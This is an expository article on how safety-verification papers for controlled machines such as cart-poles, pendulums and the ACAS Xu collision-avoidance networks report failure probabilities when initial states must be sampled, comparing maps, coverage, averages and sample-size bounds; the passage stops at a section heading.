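# Reporting safety verification results when the initial states are continuous and must be sampled

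## What is verified, and why must the initial states be sampled?

Safety verification of a control system means finding out, by proof or by statistics, how likely a machine under automatic control is to reach a state where it breaks or does harm. The machine may be a drone, a braking car or a robot arm. At regular intervals, a controller reads the machine's state (its positions, angles and speeds) and picks an action. The next state depends on the current state, the action, the laws of motion and perhaps a random disturbance. The controller is often a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a numerical reward. An engineer can learn almost nothing about how the network behaves by reading its weights, so the evidence has to come from running the system or analysing it mathematically.

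The result of a safety check depends on where the run begins. A real machine hardly ever starts twice from exactly the same state, and the states it may start from usually fill a continuous region. A verifier (the person or program doing the checking) can carry out only a finite number of checks. Papers then summarise the results as an average, a percentage or a map, and it takes some care to work out what that summary implies about the unchecked starting states.

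### A pole on a cart

A popular test case is a cart on a track with a pole balanced on top. The controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force to keep the pole upright. Gymnasium, a library of simulated control problems, documents this task on its *Cart Pole* page. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each run begins with all four values drawn uniformly at random between −0.05 and 0.05. The run ends early if the pole leans more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, and otherwise ends after 500 steps.

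The initial set, X0, is the set of states from which the system may start. Here it is a four-dimensional cube with sides of length 0.1. A state is unsafe if the pole is too far over or the cart is too far out. The horizon, the number of steps for which the system must stay safe, is 500. Guaranteeing safety forever is often impossible. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that if the random disturbance is unbounded, the system leaves its safe set in finite time with probability 1, whatever the controller does.

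The failure probability p(x) of a start x is the probability that a run from x becomes unsafe within the horizon. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it step by step. If x is already unsafe, p(x) is 1. Otherwise, if no steps remain, p(x) is 0. If steps remain, p(x) is the average of the failure probabilities of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, with one step fewer to go. They trained controllers for a pendulum and for the cart and pole, and added a fault that, with probability 0.2, makes the system execute the chosen action twice. Over their horizon of seven steps, a single start therefore has at most 2⁷ = 128 possible histories, and a computer can add up the probabilities of the unsafe ones. In a system with no randomness, each start has only one history, so p(x) is 0 or 1.

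Many methods produce a certified bound b(x), with a proof that p(x) ≤ b(x), rather than p(x) itself. Some instead prove a lower bound on the probability of success, and subtracting it from 1 gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. If success includes reaching a target, a run that never reaches it also counts as a failure.

A point bound holds for one initial state, while a cell bound holds for every initial state in a small region, called a cell. The two are easy to confuse in a table of results because both are numbers between 0 and 1, but the type of bound largely determines what the results imply. Bacci and Parker prove cell bounds. Their algorithm, MOSAIC, takes a box of states and splits it wherever the network would choose different actions. It then applies the equations of motion to each piece using interval arithmetic, which produces a box containing every state reachable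 from that piece. If any part of a box touches an unsafe state, the whole box counts as failed. The highest failure probability in the resulting finite model is an upper bound on p(x) for every x in the original box.

This takes much more work than solving for one initial state. For the pendulum, the finite model had about 160,000 states at first and about 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement.

### Why nobody can list the starts

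X0 contains infinitely many states. A computer can represent only finitely many of them, but still too many to check one by one. In single precision, each of the four cart-pole coordinates has about two billion possible values between −0.05 and 0.05, which gives more than 10³⁷ initial states.

Some methods avoid checking initial states one at a time by handling whole regions at once. The tutorial *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) describes reachability computation, which finds the set of all states the system can reach, as a technique that can "sometimes replace an infinite number of simulations". Region methods may cover only a short run, however. In 2020, MOSAIC managed seven steps on both of its test problems, whereas Gymnasium's version of the cart and pole runs for 500. Region methods also need equations for the system. *Importance Sampling for Statistical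 Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where the true dynamics are proprietary or too complicated to model, so the verifier can only choose an initial state, run a simulator and observe the result. Verifiers therefore sample initial states when region methods can't be applied or can't cover enough steps, or when a method certifies single states well but regions badly.

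A verifier who knows p(x) exactly for one initial state may still know nothing about its value at a nearby state, because p(x) is defined only by runs from x. The physics of the system sometimes links the two values, but not always. Fitzpatrick (2011), in *Basins of Attraction*, studies a periodically driven pendulum that settles into one of two motions, one favouring the left and the other the right, depending on its initial angle and velocity. He colours each initial state black or white according to the outcome. The colours form interlocking bands whose boundary is a fractal. When he magnifies a thin band, it turns out to be two or three thinner ones, and magnifying those again shows structure too fine to resolve. If the right-favouring motion were the unsafe one, p(x) would jump between 0 and 1 at every scale near that boundary.

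Fitzpatrick's pendulum has no controller, and one could hope that a good controller irons this out. Sometimes it does. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how fast neighbouring runs separate under several kinds of trained controller. For a simulated two-legged walker, changing the initial torso angle by 5 × 10⁻⁴ degrees in either direction was enough for the runs to diverge markedly after 50 steps, and the total reward varied a lot as a result. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, two of the three training methods gave controllers that pulled neighbouring runs together. The third, Dreamer V3, gave controllers under which runs from starts 10⁻⁴ apart diverged, yet they stayed in the well-rewarded region and the rewards remained stable. So chaotic motion does not by itself make p(x) jagged. What counts is whether the diverging runs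 end on different sides of the line between safe and unsafe, and Young and Pugeault measured reward, which is only loosely related to that. (Their stability figures are themselves averages over 20 sampled starts.)

The same gap appears in pure theory. Xue and Ong (2026), in *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, study systems that must reach a target while staying safe, with no time limit. An earlier result had shown that whenever the success probability from one start exceeds a threshold, there is a certificate that proves it, where a certificate is a function over the states that satisfies certain inequalities. The construction counts a run that reaches the target at step τ as γ^τ instead of 1, for some discount factor γ below 1, and the discounted value approaches the true probability as γ approaches 1. Some γ therefore suffices for each start,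 but the γ required may approach 1 along a sequence of starts. The start-by-start result then gives no common γ, and so no single certificate for the whole set. Xue and Ong close the gap by also assuming that the dynamics are continuous in the state, the safe and target sets are open, the initial set is compact (closed and bounded), and the success probability is strictly above the threshold at every start.

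Other assumptions, such as a limit on how fast p can change between states, can also allow finitely many checks to support conclusions about unsampled states. But these are assumptions about p, and the checks at the sampled points do not establish them.

### Three sources of chance

Suppose a paper reports that a system is "safe with probability 0.99". The figure could refer to three quite different lotteries.

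One source of randomness is noise in the dynamics, such as gusts of wind or an action that executes twice. Because of this noise, repeated runs from the same initial state x may have different outcomes. It is the only randomness that p(x) accounts for. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* uses "safe" in this sense. Its requirement must hold for every initial state in the set, and its probability refers only to the disturbance.

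Another is the draw of the initial state. Gymnasium draws it uniformly from a cube, so the simulator itself defines a distribution over starts. Many verification problems define none and specify only that the system may start anywhere in X0. Computer scientists call such a choice nondeterministic, and the overview *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) warns that verification by simulation cannot handle models that mix nondeterministic and random choices. A verifier who draws starts at random adds a distribution that the problem did not contain. The sampling distribution μ is the one from which the verifier draws, and the operational distribution ν describes the starts the system meets in use. The two may differ, and the verifier's choice of μ is part of the claim.

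The last is the randomness of the verifier's sample. A verifier who draws N starts today and another N tomorrow will get different results, and some samples will lead to a false report. The confidence, 1 − β, is the probability over repetitions of the whole sampling procedure that the reported statement is true. Dietrich and colleagues write their guarantee as Pᴺ(P_fail ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − β. This has what they call "two layers of probability", since P_fail is a probability over the draw of one start and Pᴺ is a probability over the draw of all N.

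One setup uses an oracle to label each initial state as failing or not failing, so it does not model noise in the dynamics separately. Unknown parameters of the machine are included in the initial state as extra coordinates that never change. Whether a source of uncertainty counts as noise or as part of the initial state is therefore partly a modelling decision, and a reader has to check how each paper made it.

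### Three questions about the same function

With p(x) in hand for every x, one can still ask different things about the whole system.

Whether every initial state is safe enough depends on the worst case, the supremum of p over X0, which is the largest value p takes or gets arbitrarily close to. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) defines the verification problem as checking that the failure probability stays at or below a threshold for all initial states. Its printed formula for the worst case has an infimum, which for failure probabilities would pick out the best initial state, but the surrounding text makes clear that the supremum is intended, and Bacci and Parker's 2020 paper uses the supremum. Xue and Ong correctly use an infimum because they bound the probability of success.

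Finding the share of initial states that are safe enough requires a threshold α and a distribution over initial states. The violating fraction is the probability of drawing an initial state x with p(x) > α, and the share that is safe enough is 1 minus this fraction.

The failure rate is the average of p under a distribution, and that distribution must be ν for the rate to describe the system in use.

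In a system without noise, p is always 0 or 1, so the violating fraction equals the average for any α below 1, as long as both use the same distribution. This is the case in Dietrich and colleagues' work, where P_fail measures both. I suspect much of the confusion between the two comes from the noise-free case, because treating them as the same is harmless until someone adds noise to the dynamics.

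### A small example with numbers

An invented system with a single state variable is enough to pull the three answers apart. Let X0 be the interval [0, 1]; x could be the pole's initial tilt on a convenient scale. Let p(x) = 0.01 everywhere except between 0.399 and 0.401, where it rises in a straight line to 0.90 at x = 0.4 and falls back again, like a tent. As a formula, inside the tent

p(x) = 0.01 + 0.89 · (1 − |x − 0.4| / 0.001).

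Suppose also that the verifier has a rather good method, which at any chosen start gives the point bound b(x) = p(x) + 0.02.

Under the uniform distribution, the tent adds 0.00089 to the average, which is the area of a triangle with base 0.002 and height 0.89. The mean of p is therefore 0.01089 and the mean of b is 0.03089. In the table, μ and ν are both uniform and α = 0.03.

| Question | Formula | From p | From b |
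|---|---|---|---|
| Is every start safe enough? | sup { p(x) : x ∈ X0 } ≤ α | No: 0.90 | Not proved: 0.92 |
| What share of starts is not safe enough? | μ({ x ∈ X0 : p(x) > α }) | 0.196% | 0.2% |
| How often does a run fail? | ∫ p(x) dν(x) | 0.01089 | 0.03089 |

The average certified failure probability is about 3%, and 99.8% of starts have a certified bound of at most 0.03. Both figures are true, but an engineer can't tell from them that a run from x = 0.4 fails nine times out of ten. Solving a nearby start doesn't help either, because at x = 0.399 the exact failure probability is 0.01 and the point bound is a sound 0.03.

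If [0, 1] is cut into ten equal closed cells and a region method is as good as the point method, overshooting the highest p in each cell by 0.02, then eight cells get the bound 0.03. The cells [0.3, 0.4] and [0.4, 0.5] both contain the top of the tent and get 0.92. The average over the ten cells is 0.208, nearly seven times the average of the point bounds for the same system. The cell bounds cover every start and show where p is high, even though their average looks much worse.

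Suppose the verifier draws 100 starts uniformly and computes the point bound at each. A single draw misses the tent with probability 0.998, so all 100 miss it with probability 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 0.82. In roughly four out of five repetitions, the verifier finds a bound of 0.03 at every start. In the rest, at least one start has a higher bound.

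## Which summary figures do verification papers report?

Bounding the failure probability in every cell, or at a hundred sampled starts, produces more numbers than a paper can print, so papers report a picture or one or two summary figures. A verifier could honestly summarize the ten cell bounds in the small example as 80% coverage, 100% coverage, an average of 0.208 or a worst bound of 0.92. Published figures differ in the same way, so the reader has to find out which calculation produced each one.

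### Maps and histograms

A map of cell bounds loses the least information. Bacci and Parker draw one for their pendulum, whose state has only two coordinates, with the pole's angle on one axis and its angular velocity on the other. The colour of each box shows its bound, so a reader can look up the bound for any initial state, including one that nobody simulated. The right-hand part of the map has a bound of 0, so no combination of doubled actions can make a run from there fail within the seven steps.

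Bacci and Parker print the map twice, before and after 50 rounds of refinement. In each round, the algorithm splits boxes whose bounds are still too high into smaller boxes and analyses those. The second map shows more safe area than the first, although the controller and the pendulum are the same. A high bound may therefore come from a dangerous initial state or just from a coarse box, and the map uses the same colour for both.

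The cart and pole have four coordinates, which rules out a flat map. Bacci and Parker offer two substitutes. One is a scatterplot that squeezes the four coordinates into two, with a bubble for each box sized by the box's volume. The other is a histogram, with the upper bound on failure probability along the horizontal axis and the total volume of the boxes with that bound as the height of each bar. To read the histogram, choose the largest failure probability you would accept, find it on the axis and add up the bars to its left. As a formula, for an acceptable failure probability α,

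certified share(α) = (total volume of cells with b ≤ α) / (volume of X0).

The small example has two bars: 0.8 of the volume at 0.03 and 0.2 at 0.92. The certified share is 80% whether the accepted threshold is 0.03 or 0.5, because no bar lies between them. The true share of starts with p(x) ≤ 0.03 is 99.8%. The certified share never exceeds the true share but can be much smaller, so the bars on the right don't measure the volume of dangerous starts.

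The histogram doesn't show where the bad cells are. If the tent in the example were at 0.7 instead of 0.4, the histogram would be the same, but an engineer who wants to keep the machine away from bad starts would need to exclude a different region. Adding up volumes also amounts to choosing a uniform distribution over the starts.

Bacci and Parker also define a single summary number for any set of initial states: the largest bound among the boxes that touch the set. In the example it is 0.92. No initial state in the set has a failure probability above this number, but one coarse box can make it too high to be useful.

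### Coverage, and why "unproved" does not mean "unsafe"

To report coverage, the verifier fixes one threshold and gives only the share of the histogram to its left. A large published case concerns ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. The original design looks up its advice in tables of more than 2 GB, which is too much for older avionics. An alternative design replaces the tables with 45 small neural networks totalling about 3 MB. Once per second, the controller advises the aircraft to carry on or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) analysed the networks and the aircraft as one system. They assumed that both aircraft fly at the same altitude, so they needed only five of the 45 networks.

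An encounter begins when the other aircraft, the intruder, comes within the sensor range of 8,000 feet. The initial set consists of every position on a circle of that radius, combined with every heading that takes the intruder inside. The two aircraft fly at fixed speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second, and the intruder never turns. A collision occurs if the intruder comes within 500 feet. Nothing in the model is random, so p(x) is 0 or 1 for every initial state.

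Clavière and colleagues cut the circle into 629 arcs of 80 feet and the headings into 316 slices of 0.01 radians, which makes 198,764 cells. For each cell, they computed boxes guaranteed to contain every state the two aircraft could reach over 20 seconds. When the proof failed for a cell, they cut it into eight parts and tried again, and they cut any part that still failed once more. The analysis took about 12 days on a machine with 24 processor cores and gave a coverage of 90.3%.

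They weighted the cells as follows, where n₀ is the number of original cells with a proof, n₁ the number of parts proved after one cut and n₂ the number proved after two:

coverage = 100 · (n₀ + n₁/8 + n₂/64) / 198,764.

Some weighting of this kind is necessary because refinement adds cells where proofs are hard. In the small example, if the verifier halves the two bad cells and then halves the two pieces that still have a high bound, there are 14 cells, and 12 of them have a bound of 0.03. Coverage is then 86% by cell count and 95% by length. Coverage was 80% before the halving, with the same system and region method, and the largest bound is still 0.92.

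The weights of 1/8 and 1/64 give the exact share of starts only if the parts contain equal shares of them, which is probably not the case here. Clavière and colleagues enclosed each arc in a box and then cut the box. Most arcs run roughly from corner to corner, so some of the eight parts contain little or none of the arc. How much this shifts the 90.3% depends on how many of the proofs came from cut cells, which Clavière and colleagues do not report.

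What about the other 9.7%? Clavière and colleagues colour these starts red on their map, and their caption correctly describes them as starts for which the system "could not be proved safe". A proof can fail for several reasons:

- The intruder really does come within 500 feet.
- The computed boxes contain positions that the aircraft can't actually reach, and one of those positions lies inside the collision circle. The procedure adds to this problem when it merges boxes to save time, which it does whenever it holds more than five.
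- The boxes stay clear of the collision circle, but the procedure can't show that the intruder has left sensor range within 20 seconds. The algorithm returns a positive answer only if it can show both.

A search for actual collisions, called falsification, could show that some of the red starts are unsafe. Clavière and colleagues leave that to future work, so under their weighting the share of starts that lead to a collision could be anything from 0 to 9.7%.

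Clavière and colleagues tentatively suggest, based on the red region, that encounters are most critical when the intruder approaches from ahead on the left or right. Coverage for those approaches was around 75%, against 85% to 100% elsewhere, and computation took about 50,000 seconds, against around 1,000 or less for the others. They may be right, but slow and unsuccessful proofs are also likely wherever the boxes straddle several possible advisories, because each advisory then needs its own boxes. They also suggest switching to a more robust controller whenever an encounter starts in a red cell, which doesn't require knowing why the proof failed.

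The distinction is harder to see with probabilities, because every cell gets a number. In the small example, the cell [0.3, 0.4] has a bound of 0.92, although the failure probability is 0.01 over 99% of its length. The tent at the cell's right-hand end causes the high bound, but a cell in which every start is harmless could have the same bound.

### Averages over chosen starts

In *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) study machines whose laws of motion are unknown. They learn the motion from data with a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value, so the predictions are also probability distributions. They then prove a lower bound on the probability that a run of this learned model reaches a goal without hitting an obstacle.

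The calculation runs backwards in time. Cells inside the goal start with a bound of 1. For each remaining cell, one step earlier, the algorithm computes the probability that the model will move every state in that cell to places with a high bound. It multiplies this probability by the bound guaranteed there, and repeats the procedure for each earlier step to get a bound on each cell's probability of success.

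Wicker and colleagues' maps include a clear case of starts that are unproved but apparently safe. When an obstacle stands between a simulated puck and its goal, the cells directly behind the obstacle get a certified success probability of 0, yet simulated runs get around the obstacle and reach the goal. The researchers attribute this to their bound being conservative.

Besides the maps, they print a table that compares certified with simulated success before and after "synthesis", which means retraining the controller to raise its certified bound.

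| Task and agent | Simulated | Certified | Simulated after synthesis | Certified after synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation, puck | 0.738 | 0.4444 | 0.986 | 0.9595 |
| Zigzag course, 2D car | 1.00 | 0.7859 | 1.00 | 0.8550 |
| Simple navigation, hovercraft | 1.00 | 0.6676 | 1.00 | 0.9706 |

The 96% in the first row is the certified bound averaged only over cells in which simulated runs began, and Wicker and colleagues restricted this comparison to starts close to the goal and in the first quadrant of the plane. It is therefore not a certified success rate for the retrained puck over all starts. The restriction is a reasonable way to test how tight the bound is, because the simulated and certified figures then refer to the same region. The gap between them for the puck shrinks from 0.29 to 0.03, which is good evidence that synthesis makes the bound much tighter in that region.

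The selection prevents any conclusion about the whole initial set. The row would be the same if the certified success probability were 0 everywhere outside the chosen subset. Readers also cannot recover the worst cell, even within the subset, or the share of cells with a useful bound. For the Zigzag course, the table reports 0.7859, although Wicker and colleagues note that the bounds are overly conservative for a large portion of the starts. Taken literally, their description also places the table's starts somewhere other than the task's starts, since the agents on that course begin in the fourth quadrant.

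Each estimate in the "simulated" columns comes from 100 runs of the learned model, so close agreement between the columns is evidence about the bound, not about a real puck or car. A simulated 1.00 means that no run in the sample failed, and any sample average has its own statistical error.

Two years later, the same group dropped the selection. In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023) steer a point mass around three obstacle layouts and average the certified success probability over all cells. They also report "certification coverage", the share of cells with a lower bound above 0. They do not report the average bound among those cells, but it can be calculated by dividing the overall average by the coverage.

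| Layout and controller | Simulated success | Average certified success | Share of cells above 0 | Average among those cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1, as learned | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 | 0.33 |
| V2, as learned | 0.805 | 0.192 | 0.484 | 0.40 |
| Zigzag, as learned | 0.815 | 0.189 | 0.193 | 0.98 |
| V1, after synthesis | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.98 |
| V2, after synthesis | 0.94 | 0.597 | 0.624 | 0.96 |
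| Zigzag, after synthesis | 1.00 | 0.710 | 0.910 | 0.78 |

Before synthesis, the three layouts have similar average certified success, about 0.2, and similar simulated success, about 0.8, but they differ in the last column. On layout V1, nearly two thirds of the cells have a guarantee, but it is weak. On the Zigzag course, fewer than a fifth have one, but success in those cells is almost certain. An engineer who can choose where to launch would much prefer the Zigzag result, and the average doesn't distinguish it from the V1 result.

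This "coverage" also differs from the 90.3% for ACAS Xu, where a cell counts only if the verifier has proved that no collision happens. In this measure, a cell with a guaranteed success probability of only 0.01 counts in full. All ten cells in the small example would count, since even the worst bound on failure is 0.92, and the coverage would be 100% instead of 80%. Wicker and colleagues point out that their measure is most informative next to the average lower bound, which a reader won't have if the percentage appears alone, say in an abstract.

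### One figure for the next run

A verifier can also skip the cells and bound the failure rate directly from complete runs. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, do this for controllers trained by reinforcement learning in an environment whose dynamics and distribution of starts are both unknown. Each sample is one complete run, with its own start, its own random actions and its own disturbances, and the run either meets the safety requirement or fails. If k of N runs fail, they choose a small β and solve

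β = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

for ε. The right-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures in N runs if the true failure rate were ε. A true rate above ε would make so few failures even less likely, so the verifier can report, with confidence 1 − β, that the next run fails with probability at most ε.

Cloete and colleagues tested a simulated robot that must reach a goal within 21 steps while avoiding a hazard. From around 10,000 runs and with β = 10⁻⁷, they obtained a bound of 0.009. The formula would have given about 0.0016 if no runs had failed, so a few dozen must have failed.

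A later test of the robot used 1,000 runs per setting, including one setting that left the controller unchanged, and gave a bound of about 0.025. This is nearly three times the unchanged controller's earlier bound, because the later test had only a tenth as many runs. Comparing such bounds across papers requires N, k and β for each, since a weaker bound may come from testing an equally good controller with fewer runs.

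The same paper gives a second kind of bound, which applies to a new controller before anyone has run it. If the new controller never makes an action more than r times as likely as the old one did, its failure rate over 21 steps is at most 0.009 · r²¹. This bound is about 0.1 at r = 1.12 and about 1 at r = 1.25, where it is uninformative. The bounds from the test runs stay near 0.025 over the whole range of r. A headline figure from this method could be either kind of bound, and the two can differ by a factor of 40.

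Both kinds limit the average of p over the distribution of starts, not p at any particular start. In the small example, a bound of 0.02 on the next run would be correct even with the tent present.

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, propose a lower and an upper bound on the probability of violating the safety constraints, together with a stated confidence. They judge the quality of the guarantee by the distance between the bounds. The lower bound is useful because an upper bound of 0.2 is consistent with a controller that fails in 19% of runs and with one that fails in 0.1%. A lower bound of 0.15 would rule out the 0.1% failure rate.

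They attach each number to a region of states, which they define with a barrier certificate, here a function that is positive or zero on the states that count as safe. The stricter number goes with the smaller region. They call the states between the two regions "tentatively unsafe" and use them to generate new initial states for training. "Undecided" would be a better word for many of these states, for the same reason as with the red cells of ACAS Xu.

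Readers also need to know which starts the pair covers. In the first phase of training, Prashant and Easwaran draw starts uniformly from the initial set. They assume that every initial state is safe, and note that an unsafe state can be removed from the distribution used to sample training starts. If verification then covers only the trimmed set, the figures can improve without any improvement in the controller. In the small example, removing the interval between 0.399 and 0.401 would lower the average failure probability only from 0.01089 to 0.01, but would lower the worst case from 0.90 to 0.01.

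### The summaries side by side

The last column applies each summary to the small example, with ten equal cells and an acceptable failure probability of 0.03.

| Summary | Quantity it measures | What a reader needs in order to interpret it | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of cell bounds | Upper bound on p at every start, by location | Horizon, size of the cells, amount of refinement | 0.03 in eight cells, 0.92 in two |
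| Histogram by volume | Share of volume with b at or below any chosen threshold | Coordinates that define volume, amount of refinement | 80% at 0.03, 100% at 0.92 |
| Largest cell bound | Upper limit on the worst case | Whether the cells cover all of X0 | 0.92 |
| Coverage at a threshold | Share of starts with a proof that p meets the threshold | Threshold, weight of each cell, result of any search for real failures | 80%, or 95% after two rounds of halving |
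| Coverage by any bound below 1 | Share of starts with some guarantee, however weak | Average bound among those starts | 100% |
| Average over all cells | Mean of b over X0 | Weight of each cell, spread of the bounds | 0.208 |
| Average over selected cells | Mean of b where the verifier chose to look | Rule for the selection, share of X0 that it leaves out | 0.03 if the selection omits [0.3, 0.5] |
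| Confidence bound on the failure rate | Upper limit on the mean of p under the sampling distribution | Distribution of starts, N, number of failures, β | At least 0.01089 in a share 1 − β or more of repetitions |

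## What do the sampled states say about the states that were not sampled?

Suppose a verifier samples 100 initial states in the small example and gets a bound of 0.03 at every one, as happens in about 82% of repetitions. All 100 bounds are correct, but even with a million more like them, they would imply nothing about any particular initial state outside the sample.

To see why, let x* be any start that the verifier didn't sample, and let v be any number between 0 and 1. The sample is finite, so there is a gap between x* and the nearest sampled start. We can change p only within that gap so that it stays continuous and equals v at x*. The new p describes a possible machine, one that becomes unsafe at its first step with probability p(x) and otherwise never does. The point bounds remain correct because p is unchanged at every sampled start, so they don't restrict p(x*), even if p must be continuous.

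In their survey of verification from data, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) call guarantees about unseen behaviour a central challenge. They sort the published guarantees by what supports them: random sampling, a limit on how fast a function changes, or known structure such as monotonicity. Random sampling requires the least knowledge of the system, but the verifier learns only about the share of initial states that lead to unsafe behaviour, not about any particular state.

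### Counting violations

Fix an acceptable failure probability α before drawing anything, and call a start a violation if its certified bound b(x) exceeds α. Let V be the violating fraction under μ by this criterion. One draw avoids the violations with probability 1 − V, and N independent draws all avoid them with probability (1 − V)ᴺ. If V is larger than ε, this probability is below (1 − ε)ᴺ. A verifier who wants to report "V is at most ε" after a clean sample, and to be wrong in at most a share β of repetitions, therefore needs

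(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, or equivalently N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2.9957 / 0.01005 = 298.07, so N = 299. For β = 0.001, N = 688. Making false reports fifty times rarer requires only 2.3 times as many draws, because N depends on β only through a logarithm. Halving ε roughly doubles N.

The result also applies to the true failure probabilities. Since p(x) ≤ b(x), every start with p(x) > α is also a violation, so at most a share ε of starts can have p(x) > α. This step relies on proven bounds. If the verifier instead estimates p at each start from simulated runs, some estimates may fall on the wrong side of α, and the report also has to allow for that error.

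If the sample contains k violations, the verifier can reuse the equation that Cloete and colleagues applied to complete runs,

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β

and report its solution for ε as an upper limit on V, because each trial is now a start with its bound instead of a run. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. With k = 0 it reduces to the rule for clean samples. One violation among 299 draws raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and a verifier who wants to keep the limit at 1% needs more draws:

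| Violations seen | Draws for ε = 0.01, β = 0.05 | Draws for ε = 0.01, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 688 |
| 1 | 473 | 920 |
| 2 | 628 | 1,119 |

The verifier has to fix N before seeing any results. Suppose someone draws 299 starts, sees one violation, increases the sample to 473, sees no more violations and reports from the second row. If V were just over 1%, this procedure would give a false report with probability 0.076. Samples with no violations in the first 299 starts contribute 0.050, and samples with one violation in the first 299 and none in the next 174 contribute 0.026. The confidence is therefore about 92.4%, not 95%.

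In the small example with α = 0.03, the violations are the starts strictly inside the tent, which make up 0.2% of the interval. The probability that 1,000 uniform draws all miss them is 0.135. A 95% chance of at least one hit requires ln 20 / ln(1/0.998), or 1,497 draws. With 299 draws, the sample contains no violations in 55% of repetitions, and the resulting report, "at most 1% of starts have a bound above 0.03", is true. If 1,000 draws produce two hits, the expected number, the reported limit is 0.63%, about three times the true fraction.

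These sample sizes are small because the claim is one-sided and V is close to zero. To estimate V to within 0.01 in either direction, whatever its value, the standard Chernoff bound requires ln(2/β) / (2ε²) draws, which is 18,445 at β = 0.05.

### Why the number of dimensions doesn't matter

The derivation uses only a yes or a no from each draw, not the state's coordinates, so 299 draws suffice whether the state has one coordinate, as in the small example, four, as in the cart and pole, or a hundred. A grid with ten values per coordinate has 10,000 points for the cart and pole and ten billion for a machine with ten coordinates. Samari and colleagues describe this exponential growth as a well-known obstacle for methods that divide the state set into cells.

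The guarantee does not identify where the unsafe initial states are. The permitted 1% may be scattered or form one solid block, and in many dimensions such a block can be wide. In the cart-pole's four-dimensional cube of initial states, a smaller cube with 1% of the volume has sides nearly a third as long as the original's (0.01^(1/4) ≈ 0.32). In ten dimensions, the sides are 63% as long.

The verifier also doesn't learn how bad the bad starts are. *Worst-Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* makes this distinction for optimisation problems, treating the probability of violating a constraint separately from the size of the violation. In the small example, the report about the 1% would still be true if the tent reached 1 instead of 0.90. A small violating fraction also doesn't limit the average of p by itself, because the average depends on how high p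 goes on the bad starts.

### The largest bound in the sample

Control engineers accepted this trade in the 1990s, when they were studying machines with uncertain parameters, such as a mass or a stiffness, and wanted to find the worst performance over all possible values. Many of these problems are NP-hard, which in practice means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case in reasonable time. Khargonekar and Tikku (1996), in *Randomized algorithms for robust control analysis and synthesis have polynomial complexity*, proposed replacing worst-case guarantees with conclusions held with high confidence, and showed that this makes the computation manageable. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, derived explicit sample sizes much smaller than the classical ones.

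Chen and Zhou (1998), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, credit both groups with a result that also applies to initial states. If N starts are drawn independently and N satisfies the rule for clean samples, then with confidence 1 − β at most a share ε of all starts has a bound above the largest in the sample. This fails only if every draw misses the starts with the highest bounds, a set of probability at least ε, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. The required sample sizes are therefore again 299 and 688. Unlike when counting violations, the verifier doesn't have to choose α in advance, because the largest sampled bound serves as the threshold.

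The largest bound among the sampled states can be far below the worst case. In the small example, it is 0.03 in 55% of samples of 299, while the largest bound over all starts is 0.92. *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach and an Extension to a Class* (2013) makes a similar point about sampled optimisation in general, stating that no clear connection is known between the solution of the sampled problem and satisfaction of every constraint.

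Chen and Zhou's contribution was to prove the result without assuming that the sampled quantity has a continuous distribution. That assumption fails whenever the quantity is constant over a whole region, as in the small example, where b equals 0.03 on 99.8% of the interval. The stated confidence is then a lower limit. In the example, the true confidence is 100%, because for every possible sample, at most 0.2% of starts have a bound above the largest one sampled.

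A single extreme draw can make a bound based on the largest value too high to be useful, so Chen and Zhou extend the result to lower ranks, such as the fourth-largest value. For 8,000 draws and ε = 0.001, their formula gives a confidence of 99.97% for the largest value and about 95.8% for the fourth largest. They suggest choosing the rank by looking for a gap between a few extreme values and the rest of the sample. But the theorem assumes the rank is fixed beforehand, and choosing it from the data lowers the confidence. A verifier who wants to choose among the top four ranks can require confidence 1 − β/4 for each.

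*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* (Chen, Zhou and Aravena, 2007) describes the philosophy of probabilistic control as "to sacrifice cases of extreme uncertainty". It argues that the resulting designs may be safer, because a worst-case proof covers only the cases that somebody wrote down, and reality may fall outside them. The paper compares two controllers by how far two machine parameters can drift before some combination makes the machine unstable. Controller A tolerates a drift of 49.6 and controller B only 46.4, but past those limits the share of stable combinations suggests that B may be more robust. The argument has some force for initial states too, because a proof for every start in X0 does not cover a start just outside it. However, it does not make the worst 1% of starts inside X0 any less dangerous.

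### Fitting more than one number

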